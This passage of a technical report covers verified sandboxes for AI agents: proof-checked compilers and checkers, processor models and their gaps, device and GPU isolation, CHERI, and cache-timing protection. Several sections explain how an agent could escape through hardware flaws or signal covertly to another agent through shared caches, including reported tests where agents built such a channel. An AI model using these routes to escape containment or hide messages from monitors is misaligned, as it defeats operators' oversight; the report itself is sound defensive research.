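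LFI's developers chose a checker that is almost as simple as possible. It has a list of allowed instructions, which a program may use in any order. The invariant is that the base register still holds B, the address register and stack pointer are in or very near the region, and the next instruction is in the region or is a permitted call to the runtime. If each allowed instruction, considered on its own, preserves this invariant and makes no successful access outside the region, then by induction no program can escape.

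Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran the checker on every possible 32-bit Arm instruction, about 4.3 billion in total. For each instruction the checker accepted, they used a formal description of Arm's instruction set and an automated solver to prove that the instruction preserves the invariant. This took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two modes. The only part they had to write by hand specifically for the proof was the invariant, which is about 20 lines long.

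A single write may straddle the boundary between unmapped memory and the host's memory, and Arm does not always specify whether the processor stops the program before any of the write takes effect. Sotoudeh and Yedidia did not assume that it does. They proved that no harm follows even if the processor always stops the program after the write's other effects.

Through the proof, the team found no errors in the checker, but they found details missing from LFI's written specification. Earlier versions of the checker had flaws because they allowed some instructions that changed registers in ways the developers had not noticed. The proof assumes that the solver, the description of Arm's instructions and the code connecting them are correct. For instructions that synchronise several processor cores, the team removed parts of the description that their tools could not handle. LFI's runtime, which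 sets up the memory and carries out every request the program makes, has not been proved correct.

LFI also runs on x86, but the same method cannot be applied directly because the checker has to recognise fixed sequences of several instructions, and there are too many such sequences to try one by one.

### Translation validation

The third remedy is to prove each translation correct separately, as seL4's developers do for their compiled kernels. If the compiler mistranslates the code, the proof fails and the developer discards the output. This removes the compiler from the trusted computing base without requiring a general proof that the compiler is correct.

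Developers still have to trust the proof tools and the mathematical descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a similar method for CAmkES, a tool that generates the code connecting components on seL4. Each time it runs, CAmkES also produces an Isabelle/HOL proof that the generated code meets its specification, so developers don't have to trust the generator.

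Validation works well for a kernel, because its developers compile it rarely and have already proved its source correct. It would be of little use for C code written by an agent, since it would show only that the binary matches the source, which may itself be hostile. A verified checker does not need the source, so it is the better choice for code of unknown origin.

| Remedy | What the proof establishes | What remains trusted, besides the processor and the proof tools |
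|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Compiled code behaves as the C source permits, if the source has no undefined behaviour | Preprocessor, part of the parsing, assembler, linker, OCaml |
| vWasm | Compiled code stays in its sandbox, whatever the source | Assembly printer, assembler, OCaml, the functions the host offers |
| LFI's checker | Accepted machine code stays in its sandbox, whoever compiled it | LFI's runtime |
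| seL4's translation validation | One compiled kernel behaves as its C source does | The description of what C code means |

### Verification of production runtimes in 2025 and 2026

Most companies use neither vWasm nor CompCert. *Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics* (McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that industrial compilers are too large to rewrite for verification. The paper's tool, Arrival, verifies one stage of Wasmtime's compiler, Cranelift, as its developers wrote it. That stage is instruction selection, which chooses machine instructions for each operation and has caused some of Wasmtime's worst vulnerabilities.

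Cranelift's developers write this stage as thousands of small translation rules, and one operation may pass through ten or more of them. An earlier tool, Crocus, checked the rules one at a time. VanHattum and Pardeshi report that Crocus reproduced three known bugs, one with a severity of 9.9 out of 10, and found two new ones. Arrival checks whole chains of rules. It proved 10,807 paths through the stage correct, covering nearly every operation in the first version of Wasm on 64-bit Arm. It takes 93% of its descriptions of machine instructions from Arm's machine-readable specification. Arrival can check 97.8% of the paths it covers in 11 minutes on ordinary hardware, fast enough to run after each change to the compiler.

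Arrival also found an error in a rule that Crocus had accepted. An 8-bit signed number ranges from −128 to 127, so dividing −128 by −1 gives 128, which does not fit, and the program should stop. Cranelift tested for overflow at 32 bits, where 128 does fit, so the program continued with a wrong result. Wasm has no 8-bit arithmetic, so the error did not endanger Wasm sandboxes, but it shows that what a proof of a rule establishes depends on how well the specification describes the processor.

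The escape flaw of April 2026 was in this same stage. According to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), researchers had verified Cranelift's rules, but nobody had updated their model after a later release changed the rules and introduced the flaw. When the developers updated the model, the flaw showed up in verification immediately. They now plan to run the proofs automatically on every change to the rules. Wasmtime had included initial support for Crocus since version 26.0, well before the developers decided to require the proofs.

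Up-to-date proofs would still have left many of the other flaws undetected. The announcement covered 12 flaws, 11 of which the developers had found in three weeks using language models. Four, including the other critical one, were in Winch, a second, newer compiler, and three more were in code that passes text between modules. The same announcement states that Cranelift "has been formally verified", which operators should read as covering only certain stages on certain processors. Other research has produced a verified Wasm interpreter and WAVE, a verified runtime, but no widely used Wasm system has a proof that covers everything from the module to the host.

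### Compared with hardware isolation

Even a small virtual machine like Firecracker's has to start an operating system. A sandbox made by a compiler needs only a region of memory and a few tables, so a host can create and delete one for every tool call. The sandbox's interface can also be much smaller than a virtual machine's. A Wasm module starts with no access to files, the network or a clock, and can call only the functions that the host supplies. If the task is to sort a table, the host can supply the input data and one function for returning the result.

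The host functions that a module can call matter as much as the memory boundary. If a file-opening function fails to check its argument, the module can access any file, and vWasm's theorem still holds. The theorem also doesn't limit processor time, whereas the real-time version of seL4 can cap it. Hardware isolation and compiler isolation both depend on the processor, but compiler isolation puts the host's secrets in the same process as the hostile code. Bosamiya and colleagues treat attacks that exploit timing or speculative execution as out of scope.

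The greatest drawback for agents is that ordinary Linux programs have to be recompiled from source to run as Wasm modules or LFI code. LFI's checker normally rejects a program from a standard compiler, and Bosamiya and colleagues noted in 2022 that Wasm did not yet support programs with several threads. A coding agent needs to open a shell, install packages that contain native code and start a database for its tests. A host could supply these functions to a module, but its developers would have to rebuild much of Linux, as gVisor's developers have done, and users would have to trust the result. Klein and colleagues avoided this work by running Linux itself as a guest on seL4.

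Compiler isolation therefore suits smaller pieces of code, such as a calculation the model has just written, a plug-in, or a library inside the trusted software around the agent. Bosamiya and colleagues tested the last case with a program that converts GIF images to JPEG. They compiled two existing C libraries, one with a known buffer overflow, into separate sandboxes within a single process. Conversion took 1.3 times as long as in native code with rWasm and 3.8 times as long with vWasm. An image that exploits the overflow crashed the native version in a state the attacker could control. In both sandboxed versions, only the faulty library stopped, and the main program kept running. In the seL4 layout described earlier, the checker that holds the passwords could use the same method for any library that reads files from the agent.

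## What processor makers do and do not document

A proof that a kernel, hypervisor or compiler enforces the sandbox boundary depends on a description of the processor. Showing that a memory access stays inside a guest requires an exact definition of what the access instruction does. The manufacturer's instruction set architecture (ISA) is meant to provide that definition, but it is written in English, so someone has to translate it into mathematics before a proof checker can use it.

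### From a manual to a mathematical model

A model of an ISA describes the machine's state, which includes the registers, the memory and settings such as the current privilege level. It then defines a single step, in which the processor fetches the instruction at the current address, decodes it and executes it. *Formalizing, Verifying and Applying ISA Security Guarantees as Universal Contracts* (2023) describes this cycle for models in Sail, a language researchers designed for writing ISA specifications.

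Take a RISC-V instruction that stores 8 bytes. It names a register with the value, a register with a base address, and a constant offset. A simplified rule for it is:

- let a = (base + offset) mod 2^64;
- if the program may write to addresses a to a + 7, put the value there and move on to the next instruction;
- otherwise, leave memory unchanged and raise an exception.

If the base is 8,000 and the offset is 16, the instruction changes only bytes 8,016 to 8,023. A verifier applies this rule wherever the instruction occurs in the kernel's machine code.

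Rules in a full model are much longer. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) presents a small JavaScript engine and a proof that its RISC-V and x86 executables never crash, whatever program a user gives them. AI agents wrote the engine, the proofs and the paper under Ebner's direction. Even for the RISC-V instruction that adds a constant to a register, the proof tool took 487 steps to derive a short rule like the one above from the Sail model.

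Manufacturers differ in how much documentation they give the people who write such models. According to *The Sail instruction-set semantics specification language*, AMD describes its instructions only in prose, and the pseudocode in Intel's manual is "just suggestive". Arm maintains a machine-readable specification, which it also uses to produce its reference manual. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, the Sail team and an Arm engineer wrote a program that translates this specification into Sail, then checked the result against Arm's compliance tests. For RISC-V, an instruction set that any company may use, researchers wrote the Sail model themselves, and RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, adopted it as its reference formal model.

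Another program then translates the Sail model into the language of a proof assistant, and verifiers usually have to trust this step too. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) lists this as a drawback of Sail. Ebner found a translation error in which missing parentheses in the generated RISC-V model made every floating-point register 8 bits wide.

### Models of x86

*Toward the Verification of a Simple Hypervisor* (2011) describes a proof that began on an invented processor because no x86 model was stable enough to use. The processor extended Y86, a simplified instruction set for teaching, with a guest mode and nested page tables.

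Shilpi Goel, then at the University of Texas, built the model that the hypervisor team had lacked. *The x86isa Books* (Goel, 2017) describes the model, which specifies more than 400 instruction codes in Intel's 64-bit mode for a machine with one processor. Goel compared its results with those of a real x86 chip. In 2026, Rui Ueyama published a Sail model based on Intel's manual and observations of hardware, and Ebner used it for the x86 half of his proof. The Sail project's own x86 model covers only the core of what ordinary programs use, according to OCaml's *package sail*.

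| Architecture | Where the model comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit Arm | Arm's machine-readable specification, translated into Sail | The complete instruction set, up to Armv9.4-A |
| RISC-V | Researchers, in Sail; now the official reference | Enough to start an operating system |
| x86 (Goel) | Intel's documents, with tests against a chip | More than 400 instruction codes, one processor |
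| x86 (Sail project) | Researchers, in Sail | A core fragment for ordinary programs |
| x86 (Ueyama) | Intel's manual and observed behaviour | Enough for Ebner's proof about an ordinary program |

None of the x86 models comes from Intel or AMD, so if a model and a chip disagree, a verifier has no official text precise enough to show which is wrong. Ebner had to restrict the model to the oldest generation of 64-bit x86 features and leave 162 floating-point operations undefined. That was enough for an ordinary program, but a hypervisor also depends on virtualization instructions and second-stage page tables, which his proof doesn't need.

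### What the documents leave out

Even a complete model of the manual would miss parts of the machine, because some chips have instructions that no manual lists. In 2018 the security researcher Christopher Domas showed that certain VIA C3 processors, an old x86 family, had a hidden instruction that gave access to a second core inside the chip. On some machines, an ordinary program could use it to gain the kernel's privileges. A kernel proof based on the manual would not have covered that instruction.

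Undocumented instructions endanger some sandbox designs more than others. A virtual machine lets its guest run any bytes as instructions, including undocumented ones. The checker in Lightweight Fault Isolation, the compiler-based sandbox for Arm, accepts only instructions on its list, and a WebAssembly module can't choose machine instructions. An operator could run either of these sandboxes inside a virtual machine to keep small pieces of hostile code from using undocumented instructions.

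Even a documented instruction may change after purchase. Processors carry out their more complex instructions with microcode, small internal programs that the manufacturer can update but rarely publishes. Google researchers reported in 2025 that several generations of AMD processors accepted microcode updates that AMD had not written. To demonstrate this, they made the random-number instruction always return 4. Loading an update requires kernel privileges outside any virtual machine, so an agent confined to a guest could not have done this. But anyone who had once controlled the host could have changed the processor so that it no longer matched its formal model.

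Management firmware runs with more privilege than the kernel. On x86, for instance, the processor can enter System Management Mode, where firmware from the computer's manufacturer handles jobs such as power control while the operating system waits. *Sockeye* (Fiedler, Häussermann and colleagues, 2025) cites Sinkclose, a flaw in AMD processors that let a kernel run its own code in this mode. Firmware at this level can change the memory of any guest, so it belongs to the trusted computing base of every hypervisor on the machine, however small.

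Manufacturers also publish errata, which list known cases where a chip does not behave as its manual describes. In 2019, Intel disclosed an erratum involving address translation. If a guest changed the size of a memory page in a certain way, some processors could lock up, stopping every guest on the machine. Linux's developers worked around the fault by changing how KVM lets guests run code from large pages. The fault did not expose data, but a proof of availability based on the manual would not have held on those chips.

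Other gaps concern how several cores share memory. Suppose x and y both start at 0. Core 1 writes 1 to x and then reads y, while core 2 writes 1 to y and then reads x. If each write took effect before the read that follows it, at least one core would read 1. On x86 both can read 0, because each core may still be holding its write in a buffer when it reads. A lock that assumes each write takes effect before the next read can let two cores into the same critical code at once. In 2010 Peter Sewell and colleagues reported an outcome on an Intel processor that they read Intel's and AMD's published ordering rules as forbidding, and they proposed a precise model that allows it. Formal models of memory ordering now exist for x86, Arm and RISC-V.

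Changes to page tables raise the same difficulty. Each core keeps copies of recent translations, so it may still use an old entry after the hypervisor replaces it. Arm therefore requires software to write an empty entry, clear the old copies, and then write the new entry. Researchers who studied these rules wrote in 2022 that nobody had investigated them in detail before, and that earlier proofs about operating systems and hypervisors had relied on major simplifications.

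Heiser reports that Arm has also stopped publishing instruction latencies, the number of clock cycles each instruction takes. seL4's developers had used them to calculate the longest time the kernel could take to respond. In simplified form, the calculation adds up the worst latency of every instruction on each path through the kernel and takes the largest total. If a path has 2,000 instructions and none takes more than 5 cycles, that path takes at most 10,000 cycles. Without the latencies, the developers couldn't repeat the analysis for newer Arm chips, and the processors it covered are now mostly obsolete. They have since redone it for open-source 64-bit RISC-V cores, whose designs anyone can read.

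The loss affects guarantees about time, such as a limit in microseconds on how long the kernel takes to stop an agent's guest, but not the proof that one guest can't write to another's memory. ISA models leave out timing, so proofs based on them can't rule out leaks through caches either.

### Devices that write to memory

An ISA covers only the processor, not the network cards and disks that bypass its page tables when they write to memory. An IOMMU restrains them by giving each device a page table of its own. In the earlier example of a machine with eight pages, guest A owned physical pages 4, 2 and 7, and guest B owned 3 and 5. Suppose the operator lets A control a network card directly. A could tell the card to place the next packet in page 5 and so overwrite B's data. If the IOMMU's table for that card leads only to pages 4, 2 and 7, the hardware blocks the write. In general, if D is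 the set of pages a device can reach and R_A the set that its guest owns, the isolation layer has to maintain

D ⊆ R_A

at all times. When it takes a page away from A, it must also remove the page from the card's table and clear any copy of the old entry before another guest receives the page.

The IOMMU's translation table helps only if the device can't bypass it. Some devices are allowed to translate addresses themselves and mark their requests as already translated. In 2019 researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere showed that a malicious device could use this feature to bypass the IOMMU under Linux. An isolation layer therefore has to control such features as well as the table, and a proof needs a model of both.

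Models of the hardware around the processor are much rarer than ISA models. Manufacturers seldom release the designs of this hardware, so Fiedler and colleagues built a language, Sockeye, for writing models from reference manuals. They used it to describe the security-relevant parts of eight platforms and found many ambiguities and two critical errors in the manuals, as well as a serious flaw in a server chip, the ThunderX-1.

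The ThunderX-1 has a controller that reserves parts of memory for trusted "Secure" software. Other software should not be able to change this memory, and Fiedler and colleagues used an automated solver to check whether their model had this property. The solver found a counterexample, because the controller let other software change the settings that define the reserved parts. Tests on the chip confirmed this. When the team changed the model so that only Secure software could alter the settings, they could prove the property for any number of steps. Marvell, the current vendor, confirmed that newer processors also had the flaw and issued a fix. The manual had described the controller's behaviour correctly, but apparently nobody had checked that behaviour against the controller's purpose.

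### Graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most AI models, are the hardest devices to include in a proof. A GPU has its own memory, address translation and scheduler, and it runs programs that its users supply. Much of this depends on closed firmware, and a verifier can't prove anything about that firmware. Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel driver in 2022, but it had moved a large part of the driver's work into closed firmware that runs on a processor inside the GPU.

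An IOMMU can limit which parts of the host's memory a GPU reaches. It does not control the GPU's own memory, which may hold data from several users. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits reported that GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not always clear a fast internal memory between programs. On one AMD card, a second program could collect enough leftover data to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user.

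A sandbox for agents can often avoid the problem. The language model needs a GPU, but the commands it writes usually don't, so an operator can run the model on one machine and the commands on another that has no GPU, with a narrow channel between them. Agents that train or test models do need a GPU inside the sandbox. The simplest precaution is to give each agent a whole GPU and reset it before the next agent uses it, though the operator then has to trust the firmware to reset it properly.

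### Incomplete specifications and faulty chips

Let C be the set of everything a chip can do and M the set of everything the model allows. A proof shows that every behaviour in M is safe. For the proof to apply to the chip, the model must allow everything the chip does:

C ⊆ M

This can fail when the specification is incomplete or vague and the verifier fills the gap with an overly optimistic guess. It can also fail when the chip departs from a complete and clear specification.

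Ebner's proof went wrong in the first way. The Sail model of RISC-V leaves others to model the instruction cache, where a core keeps copies of code it has recently read, and Ebner's first model of the machine ignored this cache. A real core may run old copies after a program has written new code, and the engine did not check whether its request to clear them had succeeded. The first model also assumed that Linux places all memory below address 2^38. Some RISC-V systems can use addresses up to 2^56, and the engine would have truncated the highest ones and accessed the wrong memory. The proof checker accepted the proof with both bugs in the code. Ebner found them when he asked a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions. Once he corrected the machine model, the proofs failed at the faulty code.

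In 2024, researchers at the CISPA research centre in Germany reported that a few vector instructions on the XuanTie C910, a commercial RISC-V processor, ignored the page tables and wrote directly to physical memory. Any program could therefore change any part of memory, including the kernel. The RISC-V rules for page tables already forbid this, so a more detailed specification would not have helped. The only defence was to switch off the chip's vector unit.

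Better documents and more cautious models solve the first problem, but the second requires testing or verifying the chip. A formal specification helps with testing because a computer can run it. Engineers can generate millions of short programs, run each on both the chip and the specification, and look for differences. These tests can find faults but can't show that none remain.

### Open cores and verified chips

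Proving that a chip matches its specification requires the chip's design, which most manufacturers keep secret. RISC-V has several open-source cores, so outsiders can attempt such proofs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) reports one for a small embedded core that is far too simple to run a Linux guest. The team had to build a new way to pass a Sail specification to hardware verification tools.

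x86 designers have done related work in private. Goel later joined a team at Centaur Technology, a small maker of x86 processors, which in 2020 described proofs that individual instructions, including their microcode, did what a formal x86 model required. The work shows that microcode is open to proof when the verifier has access to it.

If a proof about the hardware and a proof about the software use the same model, nobody has to trust the model. The hardware proof shows that the circuit follows the model, and the software proof shows that a program is correct on any machine that follows the model. Together they show that the program is correct on the circuit. A mistake in the model would either make one of the proofs fail or do no harm. *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes* (2021) mentions a simple embedded RISC-V system with such a combined proof.

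The best-known combination uses CakeML, the verified compiler described earlier, and Silver, a processor designed for verification. Ramana Kumar, one of the researchers, presented it to an AI safety audience. The workshop slides, *Verification / Security / Containment* (Kumar, 2019), describe a secure box around an AI that may affect the world only by answering questions.

In Kumar's example, the box gives the AI a number n and expects two factors, p and q. At random, half the time, the box prints the answer and gives the AI a reward of 0. Otherwise it erases the answer and gives a reward of 1 if p × q = n. The expected reward is therefore 1/2 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nothing that happens after a person reads an answer can change the reward, so the AI has no incentive to write answers that manipulate the reader. Kumar wrote these rules as a short formal specification and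 used CakeML to produce x86 machine code with a proof that the code follows them.

The rules also show how a specification can fail to capture what was intended. The task is to find the prime factors of n, but the test p × q = n also accepts 1 and n unless the part that reads the answer rejects them.

The x86 version still relied on a model of x86 and on correct loading of the code. With Silver, the team extended the proof to the circuit, written in Verilog, a hardware description language. To show that the method scales, they ran the CakeML compiler on Silver. According to Kumar, they still had to trust the commercial tools that turn Verilog into a configured chip, the external memory, and the formal requirements. The team used a reprogrammable chip on a development board and had to assume that the board behaves as specified.

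Silver has no mainstream software, so an agent that needs Linux and a package manager could not work on it. *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes* reports no known use of Silver outside the original project. A small verified processor next to an ordinary server could more plausibly run the program that checks an agent's requests and holds its passwords.

### CHERI and the proof for Arm's Morello

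CHERI extends existing instruction sets with hardware support for capabilities. seL4's capabilities are entries in tables that the kernel keeps, whereas a CHERI capability replaces an ordinary pointer in a program. It contains an address, the bounds of the memory it may access, and a set of permissions. A hidden tag bit marks it as valid. If a program overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag, and the program can no longer use it to access memory.

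*Rigorous engineering for hardware security* (Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues) gives the example of a program that stores a variable x next to a secret key. A bug moves a pointer from x to the key, and on an ordinary processor the program prints the key. With CHERI, the pointer's bounds cover only the four bytes of x, so the processor stops the program.

Programs on CHERI can shrink the bounds of a capability but never widen them. The central theorem about CHERI is that, whatever code runs, the set of capabilities a program can reach does not grow before control passes to another protection domain. Nienhuis and colleagues proved this for a version of CHERI based on the MIPS instruction set, with a specification of about 7,000 lines.

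Arm then built Morello, a prototype that adds CHERI to a high-performance processor. Its specification has 62,000 lines, or 210,000 after translation for Isabelle. A team from Cambridge and Edinburgh proved the theorem for it while Arm was still working on the design, and checked each week's new version. Light Blue Touchpaper reports that the team found three errors in the specification that would have broken the property, and that Arm corrected them before manufacturing the chip. The main proof took about 24 person-months, after about 23 person-months of preparatory work.

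The Morello proof is strong evidence that researchers can specify and check a full-scale commercial instruction set. It covers the instruction set but not the chip, and the team considered a proof of the Morello hardware beyond the current state of the art. The theorem applies to one core, assumes the page tables are fixed, and leaves out timing and the interrupt controller. Nienhuis and colleagues add that ISAs leave some results unspecified to give designers freedom, and that a malicious chip could use those choices to leak information while still obeying the specification.

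For agents, CHERI would work best as a second barrier. It could keep components apart inside the trusted software, for example by separating a library that reads an agent's files from the code that holds passwords. Morello is a research prototype.

### The 2026 appeal for shared specifications

Each of these projects specified one part of a computer, often in a form that other projects can't reuse. *Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) calls for the whole industry to build a common set of specifications for processors, programming languages, compilers and operating-system interfaces. One of its examples is a proof that a hypervisor "securely encapsulates untrusted AI components". The paper says that proving this for a hypervisor written in Rust would require tested formal definitions of the processor, Rust, its compiler's intermediate language, and the linking and loading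 steps.

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod blame incentives for the lack of such definitions. No single company owns the C language or would get most of the benefit from specifying it, and universities reward new results more than decades of maintenance. They estimate that writing the definitions would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which is more than a typical research programme provides but a tiny fraction of current spending on AI. They give no breakdown, so the figure indicates only the scale.

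The appeal does not require developers to wait for complete proofs. Engineers can immediately test a chip or program against a specification that a computer can run, and later use the same text in a proof. Arm and RISC-V already have such specifications for their instruction sets, but the appeal calls for far more, and integrating the layers is still research.

### Whether the gaps rule out a verified sandbox

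Gaps in processor documentation weaken the guarantee of a verified sandbox, but they don't prevent anyone from building one. An agent could escape through an error in the isolation layer or through the hardware or its firmware, and the total risk is at most the sum of these two probabilities. Verification can bring the isolation-layer risk close to zero but doesn't change the hardware and firmware risk. An ordinary sandbox on the same machine has the same hardware and firmware risk and a larger isolation-layer risk.

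The gain from this depends on the size of h, which outsiders can't estimate well while the designs are secret, but the operator can reduce h. 64-bit Arm has an official machine-readable specification, which makes it a better basis for a proof than x86. A machine with no GPU, few devices and no unnecessary processor features gives an agent less unmodelled hardware to attack. The operator also has to install microcode and firmware updates, even though nobody outside the manufacturer can verify them.

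Every machine with the same chip has the same hardware faults, and unlike software bugs, some of these can be fixed only by switching off part of the processor. An operator who runs thousands of agents on one type of processor should therefore not treat the machines as independent barriers, even if the isolation layer on each is correct.

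## Information leaks through timing

One guest can learn another's secret from how long operations take, even when the kernel has a complete proof and the processor follows its manual exactly. Instruction set architecture (ISA) models don't represent how long instructions take, so theorems based on them don't cover such leaks.

The usual cause is a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. A program reads the same value whether or not the cache has a copy, but the copy might arrive in 4 clock cycles and the original, from main memory, in 200. Suppose guests A and B take turns on one processor core, and A's work fills the cache when its secret bit is 1 but hardly uses it when the bit is 0. B then reads its own data and gets the right values either way, but waits longer if the bit is 1 because A's data has replaced B's in the cache.

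Noninterference, as defined earlier, requires Obs_B(s) = Obs_B(s′) for two starting states that differ only in A's secret. If Obs_B contains only values, this system passes. To rule out the leak, a proof must also show that

Time_B(s) = Time_B(s′)

where Time_B lists when B observes each value. seL4's proofs do not attempt this, because the method behind them "has no concept of time", as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) puts it.

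Taking away the guest's clock rarely helps. A program can measure time by its own progress, for example by having one thread count while another waits. An agent with a network connection can also ask an outside server for the time. The restriction is practical in only a few cases, such as a WebAssembly module with no clock, no threads and a single result to return, and even then whoever receives the result can see when it arrives.

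### Side channels and covert channels

The sender in a side channel is a victim that leaks information through its normal work, such as a program encrypting data with a secret key, while the sender in a covert channel cooperates with the receiver. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) points out that a side-channel attacker must synchronise with the victim and filter out noise, whereas a cooperating sender can make the signal as clear as possible. A covert channel is therefore the worst case for how much data can leak on the same hardware.

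Which kind of timing channel matters depends on what the operator wants to keep apart. An agent that shares a machine with another customer's workload, or with the program that holds the operator's passwords, could use a side channel to steal a key even if the software it attacks works as intended.

Covert channels matter when agents are supposed to be isolated from each other. For example, one agent might read medical records and have no network connection, while another on the same machine browses the web. If an attacker has planted instructions in material that both agents read, the first can signal the records' contents to the second without either accessing the other's memory, and the second can send them over the network. An operator who uses one agent to review another's work has a similar reason to prevent secret messages between them.

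If both agents already have unmonitored internet access, they can talk through any website, so closing the hardware channel gains almost nothing. Ge and colleagues make the same argument about public clouds, where they aim to stop only side channels.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes tests in which agents in separate virtual machines communicated through shared hardware. OpenAI had asked the agents to try. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) reports that in most of the tests OpenAI also pointed them to the channel or gave them a protocol, and that most of the channels were slow. The tests are therefore evidence of what current agents can do with help, but little evidence of how often an agent would try this unprompted. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet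 access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI has since added checks to its monitoring to spot models that try to collaborate.

Even a slow timing channel can leak short secrets. At one bit per second, leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes just over four minutes, while leaking a gigabyte of records would take about 250 years.

### Dividing the shared cache by page colour

Operating systems already control which memory each program can reach. Ge and colleagues propose that operating systems also provide time protection, which stops one program from affecting another's timing. Like memory protection, it has to work without the programs' cooperation, because some may be hostile.

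The first step is to divide any cache that several cores share. Emptying such a cache between guests would be slow, and would not help when the guests run at the same time on different cores. Many processors have no suitable instruction for dividing the cache, but the operating system can divide it by choosing which pages of physical memory each guest gets.

This works because a cache can't put data just anywhere. It consists of sets, each with room for a fixed number of lines (blocks of, typically, 64 bytes), and the address determines the set. The number of lines per set is the number of ways. A 1 MiB cache with 16 ways has 16,384 lines in 1,024 sets. A 4 KiB page holds 64 lines, which go into 64 neighbouring sets, so the cache has 1,024 / 64 = 16 separate groups of sets. Each group is called a colour. In general, a cache of size S with w ways and pages of size P has

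S / (w × P)

colours. Here, that is 1,048,576 / (16 × 4,096) = 16.

In a simple cache of this kind, physical page n has colour n mod 16. Pages 35 and 51 both have colour 3, so they map to the same cache sets and can push each other's data out. Page 36 has colour 4 and maps to different sets. If the isolation layer gives guest A only pages with colours 0 to 7 and guest B only pages with colours 8 to 15, nothing A reads or writes can push B's data out of the cache.

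Colouring has several drawbacks. It ties each guest's share of the cache to its share of memory. On a machine with 64 GiB, an agent with one colour gets 64 KiB of this cache and at most 4 GiB of memory, and the machine can hold at most 16 agents with separate colours. Large 2 MiB pages, which speed up address translation, become unusable because each one covers 512 small pages and so includes every colour. Guests also can't share a single copy of identical pages, such as those of a common library. Ge and colleagues consider this last restriction unavoidable, since researchers have exploited side channels even through shared read-only code.

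### Resetting the core and padding the switch

The small caches inside a core usually have only one colour. For example, a 32 KiB cache with 8 ways and 4 KiB pages has 32 / (8 × 4) = 1 colour. A core also stores recent address translations and predicts which way the program will branch, and both depend on what ran before. The second step is therefore to reset all of this state whenever the core switches guests.

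A reset can't help if two guests use the core at the same time. Many processors have a feature called hyperthreading that lets one core run two programs at once, and the programs share too much of the core for the operating system to separate them. The operator has to turn hyperthreading off or give both halves of the core to the same guest.

The reset creates another leak. Before a core can empty its data cache, it must write any changed data back to memory, which takes longer the more data the previous guest changed. The next guest could learn something about the previous one from when its own turn begins. In the third step, the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed, long enough for the slowest possible switch. If the slowest switch takes 50 microseconds, the next guest starts after 50 microseconds whether the work took 12 or 37.

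In this example, the padded switch takes about 0.5% of the processor's time if each guest runs for 10 milliseconds, and nearly 5% if each runs for 1 millisecond. Each guest also starts with empty caches, so it runs slowly at first. Padding requires knowing the worst-case switch time, which is difficult to establish when the manufacturer does not publish instruction latencies.

The kernel needs the same treatment as other shared memory. A's system call brings kernel code and data into the cache, which may make B's next system call faster. Ge and colleagues added an operation to seL4 that copies the kernel. When the machine starts, the initial task divides free memory into coloured pools, copies the kernel into each, starts one program per pool and exits. The copies still share a small amount of kernel data, which the kernel must access in a way that does not depend on what a guest has done.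 Device interrupts need similar care because a guest could use them to signal during another guest's turn.

### Tests on seL4 and a reset instruction for RISC-V

Ge and colleagues tested their design on Arm and x86 processors. They report that it closed timing channels "within limitations of present hardware" and describe the overhead as low. But *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) notes that the processors lacked the means to remove the channels completely, even though this experimental version of seL4 allowed no communication between guests.

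Measurements can reveal a timing channel, but a test that finds none may have measured the wrong part of the system.

The processors lacked a dependable way to reset a core. Without one, the kernel has to clear the state indirectly, for example by reading enough data to replace everything in a cache. This is slow and may miss undocumented parts of the core. Nils Wistoff and colleagues added a single instruction, `fence.t`, to an open-source RISC-V core. The instruction clears the core's hidden state, and the switch takes the same time whatever ran before. In 2023 they reported that the most thorough version slowed programs by about 2% and needed very little extra circuitry. Sison and his colleagues have moved seL4's time protection to RISC-V with this support. Commercial server processors don't have the instruction, but the result shows that manufacturers could close these channels with little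 slowdown or extra circuitry.

### How far the proof has got

A proof of time protection might seem to need the duration of every instruction. It doesn't, because it only has to show that B's timing is the same in two runs. In simplified form, the time B's next step takes is

f(d, p, m)

where d is B's own program and data, p is the contents of B's part of the shared cache, and m is the state inside the core. Nobody outside the manufacturer may know the function f. But if colouring keeps A from changing p, the reset always leaves m in the same state, and padding makes B's turn start at a fixed time, then A's secret has no way to affect the result. The argument works for any f, provided that f depends on nothing else.

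That proviso concerns the hardware. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* calls for a contract in which the manufacturer guarantees that software can divide or reset every part of the processor that affects timing. It predicted that a proof would be feasible for hardware that meets the contract. The 2023 paper then stated time protection in a form that can be linked to seL4's existing confidentiality proofs. Sison says that the current proof relies "entirely on a new hardware–software contract".

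In July 2026, Sison's team was still working on the first of its planned proofs, which concerns seL4's abstract specification. Part of this proof is showing that references between kernel objects never lead outside a fixed set of addresses. If the kernel followed a reference outside that set while serving A, it could bring B's data into the cache.

The next step is to extend the result to the C code, which requires a stronger refinement proof. Ordinary refinement compares the code's results with the specification but ignores which memory addresses the code accesses, and two functions that return the same answer can leave different traces in the cache. Both the current result and its extension to C concern only guests that never communicate, so seL4 does not yet have a proof of time protection for any useful arrangement of agents.

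### Why one-way sharing leaks backwards

Communication between programs creates another leak. Suppose an agent may send files to an analysis program that holds confidential data, but the program must send nothing back. The obvious design is a shared page that the agent can write and the program can only read. If we consider only the values in memory, data flows one way.

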